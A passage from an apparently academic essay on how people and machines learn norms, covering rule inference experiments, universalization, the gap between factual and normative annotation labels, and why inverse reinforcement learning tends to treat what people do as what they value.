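If the teacher names the two barns as forbidden, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.86 that the green barn is open. Both conclusions are more certain if the teacher is helpful. If mice could go anywhere, she would say so or see no need for a rule. Some participants reasoned this way. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) quotes one who assumed that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that."

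So the size principle can explain the reversal in a Bayesian concept learner, as long as the learner takes seriously the possibility that a rule covers only what the teacher has named. Word learners usually have no reason to consider such a narrow meaning. A child who hears "dog" for a Dalmatian and then for a poodle will expect it to cover terriers too, because few words mean "Dalmatians and poodles". But rules often do cover only two barns or two days of the week. The learner therefore makes the same inference for words and rules but needs different expectations, which is consistent with the moderate claim.

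The reversal may have more to do with communication than with norms. If a receptionist says there are toilets on the first and third floors, a visitor won't look for one on the second, although the receptionist has only stated a fact. To test whether rules make a difference, researchers could tell a second group that there is cheese in the red and yellow barns and ask whether there is any in the green one. If people mostly said no, they would be treating a list of facts the way they treat a list of permissions.

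People lean somewhat toward natural liberty over the other closure principle. When Nichols and Gaus taught participants one permission and one prohibition, the participants tended to infer natural liberty. In an earlier study by Gaus and Nichols with 114 people, those who learned prohibitions reliably inferred natural liberty, but the answers of those who learned permissions did not differ from chance. Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits an open society, where new situations keep arising and people can explore them without first getting permission. A Bayesian learner can represent this leaning as a prior, whatever its source.

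Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to assume that an act was allowed when it might be harmful. Similarity to other acts may matter more in these cases, because someone who knows that harmful acts are usually forbidden has a reason to think that this one is too, even if the rule book doesn't mention it.

Obligations are harder to extend. If mice must visit the red barn, then they may visit it, but nothing follows about the green one. Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. The adults firmly rejected the conclusion that mice must visit the green barn as well, with an average rating of 1.32, although a classifier that went by similarity would have drawn it. They leaned towards thinking Marky was free to go there. Their average rating for "permissible", 4.02, wasn't reliably above the middle of the scale, but their average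 for "forbidden", 2.68, was reliably below it.

Children aged four to six seemed to draw the opposite conclusion. After hearing that mice "have to" go into the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 said it was not okay for Marky to go into the green one. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, as adults did, and older children were more likely to say so than younger ones. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay, but this result was just short of statistical significance. Stegall and colleagues had tested 103 of a planned 120 children, and the overall difference between the three groups was not yet significant either.

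Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children are strict about norms, or that they confuse what Marky shouldn't do with what he can't do. They also wonder whether adults in societies with stricter norms would answer more like the children. The children and adults may also have had different evidence. The adults had read that the book contained only two rules, so any rule against the green barn would have been in it, but Stegall and colleagues don't mention this detail when they describe the children's story. A child may also understand "you have to go into the red barn" as an order to go there now, which would rule out going elsewhere, just as a parent's "you have to go to bed" rules out going to the kitchen.

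### Exceptions

A customer at a deli drops his spoon and asks the cashier for another without waiting in line. The rule against cutting in line has no stated exception for this. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people about 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and kept the answers of 301 participants. Approval varied by degrees across these reasons. Adding an exception for people who don't want what the line is for did not explain the pattern. Under that exception, a customer could hold everyone up with questions about a catering order for next week, while a diabetic who urgently needed to buy something sugary would have to wait.

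Awad and colleagues take the gradual variation as a sign that people weren't applying a simple rule. But each participant could answer only yes or no, so the same variation could arise if each person applied a simple rule and the rules differed between people.

Resemblance to permitted cases is not a reliable guide to exceptions either. Awad and colleagues point out that a diner who wants more tap water and one who wants another soda may delay the line equally, yet we would probably let only the first cut in. Participants also rated how each exception would affect the people in line, the person cutting in, and everyone concerned if all those in the same situation cut in. The last rating correlated most strongly with whether they approved. The correlation doesn't show whether the rating or the approval came first, because someone who already approves of an exception may expect good results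 from allowing it for everyone in that situation.

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested more directly the idea that people decide whether an act is permissible by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. They call this universalization. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one is permissible under this test because everyone already feels free to do it and most people would rather not.

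In the study's main story, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three use it, the lake will be fine, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook. In one version, nobody else is interested, and 76% of participants thought it acceptable for him to use it. In another, all the others would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish, and only 44% thought it acceptable. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his act and its consequences would be the same.

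The model compares how well things would go for everyone if nobody felt free to use the hook with how well they would go if everybody did. If $n_i$ people would use it when they felt free to, then

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\tau\,[U(0) - U(n_i)] + b\big)}.$$

Here $U(n)$ is how well things go overall when $n$ people use the hook, $\tau$ is how strongly $U(n)$ affects the judgement, and $b$ is a general leaning for or against.

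Participants might instead have inferred a norm because 19 people were holding back. To test this, Levine and colleagues had all the others refrain out of loyalty to traditional fishing, and varied only whether heavy use of the hook would wipe out the fish. John's plan was acceptable to 51% of participants when it would, compared with 93% when it wouldn't. In another variation, John ran a tour boat, so he would lose nothing if the fish disappeared. Participants still judged him more harshly when many others were interested in using the hook, which suggests they were thinking of everyone who used the lake and not only of him.

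Not everyone reasons this way. When the same people judged several versions with different numbers of interested fishers, 55% always accepted John's plan and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly where the number of interested people passed the point at which the fish would be in danger. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weaker tendency in a story about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path. Most gave the same answer whether or not other children wanted rocks too. Of those who changed their answer, 26 did so in the direction universalization predicts and 11 in the other. *How universal is universalization?* noted that the evidence so far had come only from English-speaking residents of the United States, and set out to test people elsewhere.

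It is also unclear how anyone could do the full calculation. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, in *Flexibility in moral cognition*, asked people to judge characters in a video game who sometimes have to stand in line for water. To universalize cutting in line, an observer would have to imagine all the characters leaving the line and heading for the water at once. *How do People Universalize?* describes such a world as extremely complex, because everyone in it plans around what everyone else will do. The paper therefore compares models in which people take shortcuts.

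To universalize, people first have to infer which principle someone is acting on. Levine and colleagues raise this problem for John and his fishing hook. His principle could be that anyone may use the hook, that only people called John may, or that anyone may but only on one particular day, and only the first would endanger the fish. A child who hears "dog" as Max the Dalmatian runs by has much the same problem, because the word could mean Max, Dalmatians or all dogs. A prior that favours natural categories over arbitrary ones would help with both, so people who universalize still seem to need some of the same prior assumptions as concept learners.

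The verdict itself is harder to explain as concept learning. A classifier could learn the boundary from enough verdicts about hooks if the number of interested people were one of its inputs. The participants had no such verdicts, so they had to work out the answer by imagining what would happen. For this reason, Awad and colleagues expected machines that learn right and wrong from examples to make mistakes when an exception is very different from anything in their training data.

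But people also do this when they apply ordinary concepts. Someone who needs a doorstop may pick up a dictionary and imagine the door pushing against it, without comparing it to any doorstop she has seen. If "doorstop" means something that would hold a door, people may similarly have learned that wrong acts include those that would turn out badly if everyone felt free to do them. A Bayesian learner could treat this as an overhypothesis about wrongness, but applying it would also require knowing a good deal about lakes and fish.

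She could not treat the question of whether John may use the hook as a guess about which rules the community already has. John knows that no rule forbids the hook, and when Levine and colleagues asked participants whether there was such a rule, their answers did not predict whether they thought he was doing wrong. She also could not check her verdict against a consensus, because when the other fishers wanted to use the hook too, 44% of participants thought John could use it and 56% thought he couldn't. By contrast, anyone unsure whether the dictionary will hold the door open can test it by putting it against the door.

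## Do people label violations the way they label facts?

The people who judged John had no rule covering his fishing hook. Judging should be easier when a written rule lists what it forbids. If an apartment building bans large dogs, it seems that a person, or a machine that recognises large dogs, could enforce the ban just by checking whether a dog is large. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge violations this way.

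### Four invented codes

They wrote four codes, each of which forbade three features:

- *Clothing*: high skin exposure, text or images, and short shorts or skirts.
- *School meals*: high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- *Pets*: dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- *Online comments*: negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language.

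For each code, Balagopalan and colleagues gathered 2,000 photographs or comments and had online workers in the United States and Canada label them. Some workers never saw the rule and said only whether each of three features was present. The researchers counted a yes to any feature as a violation. Other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each item got 20 labels of each kind.

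The factual questions produced more violations than the other method, although the two should find equally many if applying a rule only means checking facts. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Balagopalan and colleagues also report absolute differences of about 10 to 20 points, but these partly reflect chance. If 30% of workers in general would call a photograph a violation, two groups of 20 doing the same task would differ by more than 10 points on average.

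Factual and violation labels differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other codes in between. The test would flag up to 5% of items even if seeing the rule made no difference, so the 3.5% is no evidence that any particular comment was affected. The average gap across all 2,000 comments is much harder to attribute to chance. Among meals whose factual labels were divided, 63% had significantly different violation labels.

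Factual labels still differed from verdicts on average when the people giving them knew the setting. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this because the workers who saw the rule may have known more about the setting, and an outfit that shows little skin for a party may show a lot for an office. They asked a third group the factual questions and told them the setting, for example that they were evaluating whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's labels differed significantly from the verdicts on as many as half of the disputed items. For comments, adding the setting raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. Asking people whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference.

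Another possible explanation is that three questions give a worker more chances to make a mistake than one. Someone who wrongly says yes to each absent feature 5% of the time will condemn 14% of blameless items. Workers who saw the rule did mark 11 of the 12 features less often, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because they marked features as reasons for a verdict they had already given. Someone who had just cleared a dog would be unlikely to call it aggressive. A check on the order of the questions provides stronger evidence against the explanation. On a subsample, people's verdicts did not differ significantly when they assessed the features first, although any mistakes about the features could then have affected the verdict.

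Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels. They used older models, ResNet-50 (2016) for images and the small language model ALBERT (2020) for comments, and neither had the rule as input. On new items, the classifiers trained on factual labels predicted people's verdicts less accurately than those trained on verdicts, and they found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, replacing ALBERT with a larger model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training ALBERT on verdicts instead of factual labels improved it by about 5.5%. These results varied a lot between models, however.

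### What the gap might mean

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgement is "a holistic process" that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. Gillian Hadfield, one of the team, suggests in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that factual and normative questions trigger different decision-making processes, though she adds that the experiment didn't test this.

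One could also reply that predicting verdicts requires different labels but not a different kind of learning, since the classifiers did better with the right labels even though the networks and training method stayed the same. A network trained to estimate people's ages would also predict poorly whom a bartender asks for identification, but that wouldn't show that predicting bartenders' decisions requires a new kind of learning. On this view, a model that needs to predict verdicts should be trained on labels that record them.

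Both could be right, because one is about how people reach verdicts and the other is about how a machine can predict them. But they lead to different expectations about new rules. If a verdict is only a fact plus a rule, a machine that recognises large dogs can immediately apply any new rule about them. Otherwise, the machine may need new verdicts from people for every rule.

Later work on annotation has tried to make rules easier to apply in this way. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model that labels online content according to a written policy. Its developers trained it on policies that gave the same content different labels, so it could not succeed by learning what people generally find offensive. They also refined each policy until agreement between human labellers reached 0.9 or better. This supports the deflationary reply, since ordinary training on labels can teach a model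 to apply a policy it reads. But the refined policies had lost much of the vagueness that gave Balagopalan's workers room for judgement, and everyday rules such as a school's dress code are rarely so precise.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as a correct answer. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images, instructed annotators to go by the visible evidence and the policy text, not personal preference. People still found some items easy to misjudge when a small clause changed the correct label. The benchmark treats a person's departure from the text as a mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues instead treat people's verdicts as the standard and count the machine's departures from them as errors. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether people should establish the facts first or start from a verdict and then justify it.

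People may depart from a rule's text because they are thinking about its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used stories about rules such as a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks the text but not the purpose, while someone with filthy bare feet does the reverse. Both text and purpose affected whether 115 participants thought a person had broken the rule. They also affected the answers of four language models, now a few generations old, even in stories written after the models' training data ended. If purpose explains the gap, a machine could learn it as one more fact. But telling the factual workers about the setting, which gave them some idea of the purpose, did not close the gap.

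Machines can also be too harsh for reasons unrelated to factual labels. *PROBE* (2026) compared a language model with two human annotators on whether AI agents had violated written policies. The model found violations in 77% of 207 cases and the humans in 20%. This doesn't replicate the earlier result because the model was asked to judge violations rather than list features.

### Whether the stakes matter

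Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that workers gave items the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could hurt someone, whereas a wrong description is merely inaccurate. This would make the gap a matter of costs, as with Seldin's fire alarm. If $p$ is the worker's confidence that a dog counts as large, she should call it a violation only when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

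If wrongly condemning a dog is as bad as missing a violation, the threshold is 50%, so a worker who is 60% sure says yes. If wrongly condemning a dog is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67% and she says no, although her opinion of the dog hasn't changed. On this explanation, the verdict divides into facts and a rule after all, but workers apply a stricter standard of proof.

To test whether the consequences of a verdict explain the gap, researchers could show people the same dogs and the same rule but vary what happens after the verdict. The gap should grow if the owner faces eviction and shrink if he only gets a reminder. It should reverse if missing a dangerous dog would be much worse than wrongly excluding a harmless one. If the gap stayed the same, that would favour the view that people judge norms differently. Researchers could also check whether a single stricter threshold explains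 the difference between the factual labels for a code and the verdicts. If people gave systematically different verdicts on dogs that look equally large, scruffy and aggressive, they would have to be considering something else.

The original results don't clearly fit the explanation that people report fewer violations because of the consequences. Rejecting a photograph of a school meal hurts hardly anyone, but meals had one of the largest gaps. Comments had one of the smallest, although a violation meant that someone's comment could not stay on the forum. Americans are often reluctant to support removing comments. According to Political Science Now's *Americans Show Little Support for Content Moderation of Toxic Speech*, people who saw uncivil or intolerant posts were only somewhat more likely to support moderation than people who saw a post without toxic language. Violent threats raised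 support by about 42 percentage points. But the four codes also differed in how many close calls they produced, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of consequences.

Verdicts in real courts seem to depend on how severe the punishment is. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at London's Old Bailey from 1772 to 1871, when England abolished the death penalty for one offence after another and the American Revolution temporarily stopped the transportation of convicts. Juries became more likely to convict when punishments became milder. They may have required less proof, or they may have stopped acquitting people they believed were guilty.

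Uncertainty about the facts can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes deny a violation when they are sure of the facts. In one story in Turri and Blouw's *Excuse Validation* (2015), Doreen drives at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 55, because her speedometer is faulty. Turri and Blouw kept only participants who correctly answered questions about such facts. Of these, only half agreed that there was any sense in which the protagonist had acted incorrectly, and 92% said the protagonist should not be criticised. When new participants were asked simply whether the protagonist had broken the rules, 56% said yes. In a similar story without a clear excuse, 93 of 95 said yes.

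No threshold below certainty would explain these answers. Turri and Blouw think people avoid saying that Doreen broke the rule because it would sound like blaming her. Almost everyone was willing to say that the protagonist broke the rule "unintentionally", so they had evidently noticed the violation. The answers did not depend on how much the violation harmed society, but this doesn't show whether they would depend on what a verdict would do to the accused.

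This favours the deflationary reading to some extent. People can recognise a violation, but they also consider that calling it one may condemn somebody. Verdict labels may therefore not transfer well to uses with different consequences. A classifier trained on labels from workers who thought a violation would lead to a reminder could be too harsh if a landlord used it to decide whom to evict.

### When "normal" is partly "good"

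The factual questions may not have been purely factual either. "Large", "short" and "high" compare something with a standard. Bear and Knobe argue in *Normality* (2017) that this standard depends partly on what people think is good. They asked 92 people about 20 quantities. Some estimated the average, some gave the ideal, and others said what was normal.

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
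| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Middle school students bullied (%) | 27.6 | 2.3 | 27.3 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, though only barely for bullying. When Bear and Knobe repeated the experiment with a larger sample, three of the six exceptions appeared again. A simple mixture of average and ideal therefore doesn't fully explain what people call normal.

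In a second experiment, 101 people rated whether various amounts were large or small. They began to consider television viewing large at 3.83 hours a day, slightly below the estimated average. The ideal influenced these ratings much less than it influenced use of the word "normal". So a worker's sense of what is desirable might affect which dogs she calls large, but probably not by much.

Prototypes showed a stronger effect. Participants rated descriptions of grandmothers, dogs, salads and five other categories. The grandmother they rated most average loved her grandchildren but was sometimes grumpy and wanted to be alone. They rated a sweeter grandmother, who told stories and knitted, as less average but more prototypical. One of the three questions used to measure prototypicality was whether she was a "good example". That wording may have invited praise, though answers to the three questions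 were fairly consistent.

Bear and Knobe also ran the experiment with stagnars, the invented hunting tools that Heyes cites. They added a control in which participants had to show an average stagnar instead of a normal one. These participants did not drift towards the best length for hunting, so people hadn't just misremembered the lengths. They could still tell the average from the ideal when the question required it. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports that some language models also confuse what is likely with what should happen, depending on how clearly a question separates the two.

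Other judgements that sound factual are also sensitive to norms. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) replicated and extended twelve studies of this effect in two large experiments and found that it depends largely on whether the person who broke the norm knew they were breaking it.

Ordinary prototypes already contain some evaluation, which lends some support to Churchland's view that people learn norms as prototypes. But people who think an obedient dog is a better example of a dog still count a disobedient one as a dog. Similarly, a good length only makes a stagnar useful, and nobody has a duty to make stagnars that length. These experiments therefore show a role for values in concept learning, but not for permissions or obligations.

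Bear and Knobe suggest how children might get from "is" to "ought". A child who hears what Hibbles eat may conclude that this is *normal* for Hibbles, and the idea of normal already carries some approval. The child would then not need to learn a frequency first and derive a rule from it. Likewise, the newcomer at the office might think of socks as normal there before deciding whether they are a habit or a requirement. Bear and Knobe concede that people might instead store the average and the ideal separately and combine them only when asked what is normal.

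## Why inverse reinforcement learning tends to learn what people do

A program that infers what people want by watching them can move from "is" to "ought" as easily as the children who heard about the Hibbles. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This method tends to have a descriptive bias, meaning that it treats what people do as what they value or ought to do.

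### From behaviour to rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested that a machine could learn a skill by inferring what an expert was trying to achieve, and that a scientist could use the same method to learn what an animal or a person wants. They found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A function that scores every action 0 fits all behaviour, because it makes no action worse than another. To choose among the functions, they looked for the one under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the most. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as requiring the expert to outscore every other way of behaving by some margin. This requirement is a problem when the expert makes mistakes.

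Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes in the same way as inverse planning does. If $\zeta$ is a whole course of action, such as a route across town, and $R(\zeta)$ is its total reward, then

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}}.$$

In Ziebart and colleagues' model, two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. They tested the model on data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The model learned how much the drivers disliked various kinds of road and turn. On new trips, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

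Much of the descriptive bias comes from how the program learns. It adjusts the rewards until its own trips contain the same features, on average, as the drivers' trips. If drivers average two hard left turns per trip, it adjusts the reward for hard left turns until its own trips also average two. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a learner who matches these averages does as well as the drivers by the drivers' own standards, whatever those are. This helps a program that plans routes, but it also means that the rewards are fitted only to what the drivers do.

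Inverse reinforcement learning may consist largely of classification. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the maximum-entropy version into two steps. First, a classifier learns to predict which action a person will take in a given situation, using the actions people took as labels. A few regressions then turn its predictions into rewards. The second step relies on an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, and if it is wrong, the inferred rewards may not be the person's own.

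### Nine drivers in ten

Suppose nine in ten drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, and treat this as a choice between two options. By the formula above,

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \frac{e^{R_{\text{speed}}}}{e^{R_{\text{limit}}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_{\text{speed}} - R_{\text{limit}} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2.$$

The inferred reward favours speeding, though most of these drivers may say that people ought to slow down. Watching a million more drivers would only make the estimate more precise. A self-driving car that maximised this reward would speed every time, rather than nine times in ten.

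The figure of 2.2 may describe what moves drivers well, but it is a mistake to treat it as their opinion of speeding. It combines their hurry, their habits, their poor sense of the risk and the pressure of the traffic behind them.

The opposite mistake can happen when people comply only from fear. If the police put up a camera and nine in ten drivers now keep to the limit, the inferred reward for keeping to it is 2.2 higher than for speeding, even though the drivers may still think the limit is absurd.

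An example from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, shows how both mistakes can arise. A simulated shopper can buy a trinket that costs \$30 and is worth \$60 to it, for a gain of 30, or steal it. If the shop catches shoplifters with probability $q$ and the penalty is 100, stealing gains the shopper $60 - 100q$ on average. The shopper steals when $q = 0.1$, because stealing is then worth 50, but pays when $q = 0.5$, because stealing is then worth only 10. It has no respect for property in either case. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a program that learns from the shoppers who steal will learn to shoplift. A program that learns from the shoppers who fear the penalty will learn to pay, but if its model leaves out the penalty, it may infer that they like paying. If its model includes the penalty, it can correctly infer that they see nothing wrong with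 theft, but it still won't have learned that theft is wrong.

It matters less that people act out of fear if the aim is only to find out which norms a community enforces. When drivers obey the speed limit out of fear, their behavior is decent evidence that somebody enforces it, even if we can't infer much from it about what they value.

### Three sources of the bias

Both driving examples go wrong because the method assumes that conduct reveals values. The bias has two other sources.

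One reason is that a norm and a taste can lead to exactly the same acts. If diners return their trays nine times in ten, they may get 2.2 units of pleasure from a clear table, or they may lose 2.2 units if they break a rule by leaving the tray. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

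Watching people in more settings helps to some extent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer can resolve much of the ambiguity about rewards by seeing people with the same rewards act in sufficiently different environments. This would tell her how much reward diners lose by leaving a tray, but not whether the loss comes from a taste or a rule. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that placing agents in different groups let them distinguish what the agents want for themselves from how much they care about others. A similar test for norms might compare what diners do in company and alone. But it would misclassify anyone who follows rules in private, as many participants in Gächter and colleagues' experiments did.

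Leibo and colleagues would question whether preferences can be separated from norms at all, because they think people's preferences are products of their groups' norms. Someone who grew up in a home where nobody wore shoes may dislike shoes indoors. Even so, it matters whether she would object if a guest kept his shoes on.

The last reason inverse reinforcement learning tends to learn what people do is that acts everyone avoids never appear in the data. Arnold and colleagues observe that people have norms partly so that nobody needs to try everything, and a robot should not have to experiment to learn that it mustn't stab anyone. If a program lists stabbing among the options, it can give stabbing a very low reward because nobody chooses it. But it would give hopping to work a very low reward for the same reason, although it is harmless. A program that scores acts only by general features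 such as speed and effort may do worse. If it learned from data on people tidying rooms that they like to finish quickly, it would give a fairly high score to throwing everything out of the window.

### Values and mistakes

A better theory of human error might correct the assumption that conduct reveals values. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that such a theory cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations.

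They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and blunders. The observer wants to know $R$, but sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, which is what the person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that she knows the whole policy, so she can already predict everything the person will do. A driver who always speeds could then be any of these people:

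- He likes speeding and is good at getting what he likes.
- He wants nothing at all, and would drive fast whatever he wanted.
- He wants to drive slowly, and always does the opposite of what would get him what he wants.

Every reward function fits the driver's behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into that behaviour. So whatever a machine does to help the driver, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

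Learners usually escape such problems by preferring simple hypotheses. That is a good reason to think that someone who says "plus" means addition and not quus. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. They argue that it doesn't help here:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
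2. A silly pair needs hardly anything more than the behaviour. One example is "the reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and does $\pi$". Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as two minus signs cancel. It also adds almost nothing to the program's length. So simplicity can't tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

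The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the pair most of us would endorse is much more complex than the silly ones. They don't prove this, but their reason is that the pair would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The point about reversal doesn't depend on this claim about complexity.

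The result gives some support to the strong claim that a learner could succeed fully at classification and still miss what matters. All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so any of them will do for someone who only wants to predict the driver, but someone who wants to help him needs the right one. The result is about one person's values, though, not a community's norms. If a norm exists because people enforce it, an observer can learn a good deal about it from their behaviour without knowing anyone's underlying values.

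Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". In their view, people can judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, because they share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or an error, which they can't have derived from observation alone.

Observing a person's thoughts might help too. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She might want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but an observer who saw Alice calculating odds could guess which one she had. The observer would still have to know which of her thoughts were about odds.

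Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming resource rationality, which means that people's errors come from a sensible use of limited time and thought. This assumption makes the driver who always defeats his own purposes very unlikely, because being reliably wrong takes as much thought as being reliably right. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought they would be extremely hard to apply. The assumption seems sensible, but people's behaviour could not have established it.

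### The case for explicit norms

A reward function can also be the wrong kind of thing to learn. Suppose Anna and Ben take turns to wash up, so Anna should wash the dishes one night and leave them the next. If the reward depends only on the situation in front of her, the same action is best every night, and a program that follows that reward will be wrong half the time. Arnold and colleagues prove this for a small abstract example with the same structure. The program could keep track of who washed up last, but then someone has to tell it which parts of the past matter. If it kept track of everything, it would never meet the same situation twice and would have nothing to generalise from.

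They also argue that a program that copied people perfectly might know what to do without knowing why. Someone may comfort a person in pain by calling a nurse or by holding their hand, and both acts can fulfil the same norm. A robot in a queue should be able to say that it is waiting for a ticket and that this is how queues work. People need such explanations to correct a machine's mistakes.

Arnold and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. The machine stores norms as explicit logical statements and seeks reward only through the actions that best satisfy them. A rule against leaving with unpaid goods would then stop the simulated shopper from stealing, even if the shop rarely caught anyone. The machine still needs a source for these rules. People could state them, or the machine could infer them from behaviour. But a machine that inferred its rules from shoplifters would still have the original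 problem, and Arnold and colleagues accept that bad examples are a problem for any method that learns morality by observation.

### Are preferences the right target?

Even a machine that knew exactly what people preferred might not know what it ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A driver who is late may consider the time, the danger and the law separately before he decides to speed. A reward function records his decision but not that he thought speeding was against the rules. His preference may also be one that others should not have to accept.

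Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on them. A self-driving car, for example, would follow rules that pedestrians could also accept, rather than drive as fast as its passenger likes. They still think reward learning is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

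This changes what a machine has to learn, but doesn't make learning it easy. People can agree to a standard and then break it, so their behaviour is a poor guide to the standard they agreed to.

### Modelling people's mistakes

One remedy is to build human error into the inference. Suppose speeding saves a driver time worth 2.7 to him now, but brings risk and guilt that amount to a harm of 5 later. If he gives later harm only a tenth of its proper weight, he acts as if speeding were worth $2.7 - 0.5 = 2.2$, and speeds nine times in ten. A program that assumed this error could infer that speeding leaves him 2.3 worse off. But if the later harm is 1 and he gives it half its proper weight, he also acts as if speeding were worth 2.2, and it leaves him 1.7 better off. Whether the program concludes that speeding is good or bad for him therefore depends on the error it assumes, as Armstrong and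 Mindermann's result would lead one to expect.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that inferring rewards from behaviour can be very fragile when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known and training a program to predict rewards directly from behaviour. This is supervised learning again, so to use it for norms, someone would have to supply cases in which it was already settled what people ought to do.

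*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with a different kind of error. Earlier methods assumed that people's behaviour stays the same over time, but people often act badly because they are still learning. If the newcomer at the office wears shoes on Monday and socks from Tuesday onwards, she has probably learned something, rather than having only a mild preference for socks.

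Better models of error can therefore weaken the assumption that behavior reveals values, if someone supplies the right model. But they don't show whether the newcomer's socks reflect a taste or a duty, or provide any information about acts that no one performs.

### Inferring what is off limits

Another remedy is to infer constraints instead of rewards. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from a known reward, such as one for reaching a goal by a short path, and predict what people would do if nothing were forbidden. They then look for a constraint that would explain why people didn't do it.

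Suppose 60% of people crossing a park would cut across the lawn if they could, but five people in a row walk around it. If $m$ is the probability that an unconstrained person would break the constraint, then $N$ people who all respect it make it more likely by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{N} = \left(\frac{1}{0.4}\right)^{5} \approx 98.$$

This is the size principle again, with paths in place of examples.

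In a test with 16 volunteers, Scobee and Sastry learned how people walk through an empty space, then inferred from new walks that there was an obstacle in the middle. The method also wrongly marked three other places as blocked. The equivalent for norms would be to watch the same people before and after a rule came into force.

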